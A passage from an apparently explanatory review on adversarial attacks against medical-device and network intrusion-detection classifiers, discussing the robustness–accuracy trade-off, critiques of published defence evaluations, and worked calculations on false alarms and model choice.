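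If only the Bluetooth link is protected, the reading could still be changed on the phone. The authentication code should therefore travel with the reading from the sensor to the server. This is difficult to arrange. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that medical software often has to work with several brands of each device. Manufacturers would need to agree on a format and a safe way to share keys, and some older devices could not run the cryptography.

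Authentication also fails if an attacker steals the key, and it can't detect the sensor interference described earlier. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), which concerns general systems that combine computers with physical equipment, warns that a breach of the cryptographic and communication layers leaves the physical layer open to manipulation. Checks on the readings themselves still help in those cases, especially if they use a second sensor that the attacker does not control.

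## The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy

Training a model to resist attack often makes it less accurate on ordinary data. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 22 percentage points on twelve-lead ECGs but by less than half a point on single-lead ones. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable or caused by current methods. The answer matters to manufacturers because nearly all the readings a medical device handles have not been altered by an attacker.

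### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss can be inevitable. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some features predict the correct label very well in combination, although an attacker can easily alter each one.
2. Within the budget, the attacker can change all of these features so that they point to the wrong label.
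3. A model that stays accurate under attack must therefore mostly ignore them.
4. The remaining features predict the label less well, so the model's clean accuracy falls.

They illustrated this with a simple mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1, which could stand for arrhythmia and normal rhythm. One stable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

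A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. The average therefore has the correct sign 99.87% of the time and predicts the label much better than the stable feature does.

An attacker with a budget of 0.6 moves every weak feature by that amount against the label. Their average then varies around −0.3y and has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The same change moves the stable feature from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign stays the same and is still correct 95% of the time.

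The table shows how the result depends on the budget.

| Budget for each feature | Average of weak features correct (%) | Stable feature correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 97.72 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 84.13 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 50.00 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 95 |

When the perturbation budget is below about 0.136, the weak features are the better choice even under attack, so the model should keep using them.

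Combining both kinds of feature does not remove the problem. The best combination for unaltered data is right 99.95% of the time but only about 0.6% of the time under an attack with a budget of 0.6. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier. If the stable feature is right with probability p and the classifier makes errors on a share δ of unaltered inputs, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most

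δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. Among 10,000 inputs, 500 would have a misleading stable feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) makes at most 100 errors, so it must be right on at least 400 of them. It therefore follows the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where they conflict with the stable one. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 9,500 inputs, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier still follows them in at least 80% of these cases, so it is right on at most 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs, or 19%.

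A classifier with 96% clean accuracy could have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the stable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the data's distribution. The model also suggests that adversarial examples transfer because classifiers trained on different samples all learn to rely on the same weak features.

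### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is avoidable for real images, because a model can be both robust and accurate if the classes lie far enough apart.

Suppose every ECG with an arrhythmia differs from every normal one by at least 2r, measured by the largest difference at any single sample. A model could give each recording the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes an arrhythmia recording by less than r, the altered version is less than r from the original and more than r from every normal recording, so the model labels both versions correctly.

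Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four collections of images. For handwritten digits, the closest training images from different classes were 0.737 apart, and the usual attack budget is 0.1. For small colour photographs, the distance was 0.212 and the usual budget is 0.031. Photographs of house numbers met the condition only after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples. In the mathematical model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, because an input with either label can have any values for the weak features.

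For large inputs, however, separation is easy. Each small photograph contains 3,072 values, and two photographs are 0.212 apart if one of those values differs by that much. The proof also shows only that a robust and accurate model exists, and an engineer still has to find it from a limited number of examples.

In practice, adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy. On the small colour photographs, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD, while adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%. On its training images, the adversarially trained network was 99.84% accurate without an attack and about 93% accurate under PGD, so its resistance to attacks carried over poorly to new images.

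Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods. They reduced the loss of clean accuracy with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On images of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under the PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The network's clean accuracy was still about 2.6 points below the 96.66% reached by an ordinary network with dropout. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy.

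### More data

Another objection is that robust models simply need more examples. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) argues that a model may have to be more complicated to ignore small changes to its input, and that complicated models need more data. In an experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), extra unlabelled data raised the robust model's clean accuracy above that of ordinary training. The method, robust self-training, uses an ordinary model to label the extra data and then trains a robust model on all the data.

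The amount of training data may matter more than whether it is labelled. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled photographs produced over 95% of the gain in robust accuracy achieved with the same number of labelled ones. But the extra data must resemble the original data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the unlabelled set to one million images brought no further gain, because the additional images fitted the original classes less well.

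Researchers have not yet closed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, even for images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared networks of the same design and found that adversarial training still substantially lowered clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human robustness on small photographs would take an impractical amount of computation. The loss of clean accuracy may not be inevitable in theory, but a manufacturer should expect it.

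### Which argument fits medical data

There seems to be no published measurement of how far apart the classes are in medical data. The answer probably differs between tasks.

Some medical classes have no gap between them. If fasting glucose above 125 mg/dL counts as high, genuine readings of 124 and 126 mg/dL belong to different classes, and a change of 2 mg/dL can turn one into the other. More data will not separate these classes. However, errors this close to the threshold usually do little harm, so a manufacturer could accept them and concentrate on preventing larger ones.

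The trade-off looks easier to avoid when distinguishing atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm. The cardiologists in the ECGadv study relied mainly on the intervals between heartbeats, and an attacker who can change each sample by only 10 microvolts can't move a heartbeat. A model that used these intervals could be both robust and very accurate. Heart attacks are harder to detect robustly, because Jia and Liao's perturbation was large enough to imitate one of their signs, the raised ST segment. A model that ignored all changes of that size would also miss some real heart attacks.

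Network traffic may contain attack records that no model can separate from normal ones. In WUSTL-EHMS-2020, for instance, spoofing leaves the packets unchanged, so without the hardware address some attack records may look almost the same as normal records.

Medical datasets are often small, and adversarial training on a small dataset could raise or lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it as the number of images grew. The 22-point loss on twelve-lead ECGs shows that medical developers can't count on this benefit. Wiedeman and Wang suspected that a larger network would have avoided that loss, which would mean it was due to the method used.

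Developers could use the large amounts of unlabelled data from wearables for robust self-training, but home recordings are noisy. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as low-quality images were removed from the training data. If the same is true of heart recordings, removing the noisiest ones could reduce the clean accuracy lost to a defence. Developers would then need to check that the model still works on noisy recordings from real patients.

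### What intrusion-detection studies report

Recent studies of intrusion detection report very different losses in clean accuracy, and none of those compared here used medical traffic. Le, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, tested a defence that combines an input filter, an ensemble, adversarial training and an anomaly detector. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents ADV_NN, a neural network trained on gradually stronger attacks. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, added FGSM examples to the training data of an XGBoost detector.

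The table compares their detectors before and after the defence. Accuracy under attack is an average over six attacks for Le and colleagues, accuracy under PGD for ADV_NN, and accuracy under FGSM for Gurung and colleagues.

| Detector and data | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Attacked, before (%) | Attacked, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, XGBoost, RT_IOT2022 | 99.5 | 77.5 | 56.2 | 77.1 |
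| Le and colleagues, TabNet, RT_IOT2022 | 97.9 | 76.7 | 91.1 | 76.5 |
| Le and colleagues, residual network, RT_IOT2022 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Le and colleagues, XGBoost, Web_IDS23 | 98.3 | 55.9 | 41.1 | 54.5 |
| Le and colleagues, residual network, Web_IDS23 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |
| ADV_NN, compared with an ordinary neural network | 78.6 | 86.0 | 47.0 | 83.7 |
| ADV_NN, compared with a random forest | 95.2 | 86.0 | 49.8 | 83.7 |
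| Gurung and colleagues, XGBoost, NF-ToN-IoT-v2 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 39.4 | 94.5 |

XGBoost lost 42 points of clean accuracy in one test and almost nothing in another. The largest losses seem to have little to do with robustness. The filter used by Le and colleagues replaces each feature with the median of that feature and its two neighbours in the table. A median filter can remove a spike from an ECG, where neighbouring samples are related, but the columns of a traffic table have no natural order. If the scaled values for packet count, duration and total bytes are 2.0, −0.5 and 0.3, the filter changes the duration to 0.3.

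In tests of different filter sizes on RT_IOT2022, accuracy fell from about 99% with no filter to about 78% with one. This drop is nearly the whole loss shown for XGBoost. On Web_IDS23, XGBoost with adversarial training alone stayed close to its original clean accuracy and averaged about 92% under attack. The full defence lost much more clean accuracy and reached only 54.5% under attack.

The gap between clean and attacked accuracy is a poor measure of a defence because it can shrink even when the model becomes less accurate. For TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 0.3, a 96% improvement by this measure. But TabNet was less accurate on both clean and attacked data after the defence, and its accuracy under attack fell by almost 15 points.

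ADV_NN's accuracy on clean data is higher than an ordinary neural network's but 9 points lower than a random forest's. The 9-point loss is the relevant figure because a hospital would compare ADV_NN with the best detector it could otherwise use. About 17% of ADV_NN's warnings on clean data were false, compared with 4% of the random forest's.

The benefit of ADV_NN is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of results for its baseline network. One passage reports 78.56% clean accuracy and about 47% under PGD, while another reports 85.35% and 82.25%. The second baseline may already include adversarial training. If so, the paper's additions to standard adversarial training improved robust accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

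The retrained detector of Gurung and colleagues achieved a near-perfect overall result but found only 28% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts messages between two devices. It had found 30% before the defence. This weakness would matter in a hospital, but it barely affects the overall accuracy because these attacks make up only 2,317 of 3.9 million test records.

### Why a weak test makes a defence look free

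If a study reports no loss of clean accuracy, the defence may be very good, or it may be useless and the attack too weak to show it. Readers can't tell which from clean accuracy, because a defence that does nothing also leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

In the mathematical model of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose a team relies on the average of the 100 weak features and claims to test it with a budget of 0.6. The attack's step size is badly chosen, so it moves each feature by only 0.1. The team would report 99.87% clean accuracy and 97.72% under attack, and might conclude that robustness requires almost no loss of clean accuracy. An attack that used the full budget would reduce accuracy to 0.13%.

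In the test of ADV_NN, the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could change each feature by at most 0.10. It could not reach the largest stated budget of 0.15, so the results for budgets of 0.10 and 0.15 should be the same.

Even an attack that can just reach the limit of its budget may be too weak. *FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025), which used general network traffic, set ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.10, so a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Yang and colleagues set each of their ten steps to a fifth of the budget, which allows several changes of direction. Alajaji states that the settings were chosen to make experiments comparable, not to maximise the attack's success. The attack still lowered an undefended neural network's accuracy from 98.4% to 79.2%, but a stronger one might have lowered it much further.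 In the same study, adversarial training took 2.1 times as long as ordinary training.

The table compares how the four studies tested their defences.

| Study | Strongest standard attack | Limits to keep traffic feasible | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Ten-step PGD | Yes, in one test: valid ranges and features the attacker controls | Yes, for two models |
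| ADV_NN | Ten-step PGD that stops short of its largest budget | None described | No |
| Gurung and colleagues | Single-step FGSM | None described | No |
| Alajaji | Ten-step PGD that can just reach its budget | Only a limit on each feature | No |

The test by Gurung and colleagues is the weakest. XGBoost has no usable gradient, and they do not explain how they computed one for FGSM or give the value of ε. They trained and tested on the same type of attack. They also seem to have computed the test examples on the original detector rather than the retrained one, in which case the 94.5% shows only that the retrained detector recognises examples computed on the original.

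*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), a study of general Internet of Things traffic, has the same problem with stored examples. It compares ten defences on 36 adversarial datasets, made by combining nine attacks with four budgets. No single defence was best against every attack, which is a good reason to test against more than one attack. The description suggests that the examples were computed on an undefended network. If so, the comparison measures how well each defence resists transferred attacks, and is much weaker evidence of how well it resists an attacker who targets the defended model directly.

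Feasibility affects the results less predictably. Testing with impossible traffic can exaggerate the danger to an undefended detector, as Grini and colleagues found. It can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence that only learns to recognise such traffic. Limiting both training and testing to feasible traffic would give a better measure of a defence's benefit. It could also reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because the model would not have to resist impossible changes.

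Le and colleagues cite research by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showing that many published defences failed against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They also ran their own adaptive attack against the filter, the ensemble and the anomaly detector together, and it lowered accuracy only slightly more than standard PGD did. This is better evidence than the other three studies offer, but the attack covered only two models, and for XGBoost it had to rely on transfer or black-box search.

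Testing is no more consistent across industrial systems. Alsaidlani and colleagues found that half of 28 attack studies considered only white-box attackers, while 21% considered only black-box ones. Only one compared the two against the same model. They also cite a detector whose score fell from 98.09% to 43.6% when it faced a different kind of attack.

A sound test of a new defence would therefore include these checks:

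- Compute the attack on the defended model, with enough steps and several random starting points.
- Increase the budget until accuracy collapses. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker can change the input completely, the attack is faulty.
- Add an attack that needs no gradients, in case the defence hides them.
- Design at least one attack against the defence itself, including any filter or detector.
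- Report detection and false-alarm rates for each class, next to those of the best undefended model.

Results at several budgets are more useful than a single figure. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network for small colour photographs had 92.08% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 86.44% at a budget of 1/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. Reporting only the result at 1/255 would make the network look nearly twice as accurate under attack as reporting only the result at 8/255.

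Adaptive tests take skilled work, because testers must design an attack for each defence. AI agents could do some of this work, since a program can check whether the model misclassifies an altered input. None of the intrusion-detection studies compared here used agents this way.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose a manufacturer has two models. Model A is 99% accurate on genuine readings and 20% accurate under attack. Model B is 95% accurate on genuine readings and 80% accurate under attack. If a share q of all readings is attacked, their error rates are

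A: 0.01(1 − q) + 0.80q = 0.01 + 0.79q

B: 0.05(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.05 + 0.15q.

The two are equal when 0.64q = 0.04, or q = 6.25%. The table shows the errors among 100,000 readings a day.

| Share of readings attacked | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,079 | 5,015 |
| 6.25% | 5,938 | 5,938 |
| 10% | 8,900 | 6,500 |

Model B makes fewer errors only if more than one reading in 16 is attacked, which seems very unlikely for a medical device. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which pass ordinary street signs far more often than altered ones. They warn that designers may decide to do without robustness if it reduces accuracy.

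But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 genuine readings come from emergencies, and each model has the same accuracy on emergencies as on other readings. Suppose also that a false alarm does one unit of harm, and a missed emergency or a successful attack does 100.

| Source of harm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 × 1 = 999 | 4,995 × 1 = 4,995 |
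| Missed emergencies | 1 × 100 = 100 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Total without attacks | 1,099 | 5,495 |
| Average added by each attacked reading | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |

Without attacks, model B causes 4,396 more units of harm a day. Each attacked reading reduces this difference by 60 units, so model B becomes the better choice at about 73 attacked readings a day, or 0.07% of the total. If a successful attack can kill a patient, counting it as equal to 100 false alarms is far too low. With a weight of 100,000, one attacked reading every two weeks would favour model B. The choice therefore depends more on the weights, which clinicians should set, than on a point or two of accuracy.

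The calculation also assumes that attacks are spread at random. A real attacker chooses the patient and the moment, and may try again after a failure. If each attempt against model B has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Model B would delay such an attacker but probably not stop them unless the system reacts to failed attempts.

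### The cost of one percentage point

At 100,000 readings a day, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a nurse needs two minutes to check each one, the extra alarms add about 33 hours of work a day, more than four eight-hour shifts. About 350 continuous glucose monitors would produce this many readings, so each patient at home would get roughly three more false alarms a day.

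False alarms also make genuine ones harder to notice. Suppose the system detects 95 of the 100 emergencies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 12 is genuine. At 2%, about one in 22 is genuine. If staff stop trusting the alarms, the defence will harm patients even when nobody attacks the system.

A manufacturer could limit this loss of accuracy by using the robust model only where an error is most dangerous. In an insulin app, model A could handle routine readings, while any extra dose would require both models to agree. If each model can answer only "dose" or "no dose", they disagree on 4% to 6% of genuine readings. Asking for a finger-prick test after every disagreement would mean 4,000 to 6,000 tests a day. Checking only the readings for which model A recommends a dose would reduce this number. If there are 2,000 such readings a day, and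 the models disagree on them at the same rate, 80 to 120 tests would be needed. An attacker who wanted to cause a false dose would have to fool both models with the same reading, and could do so for at most 20% of attacked readings.
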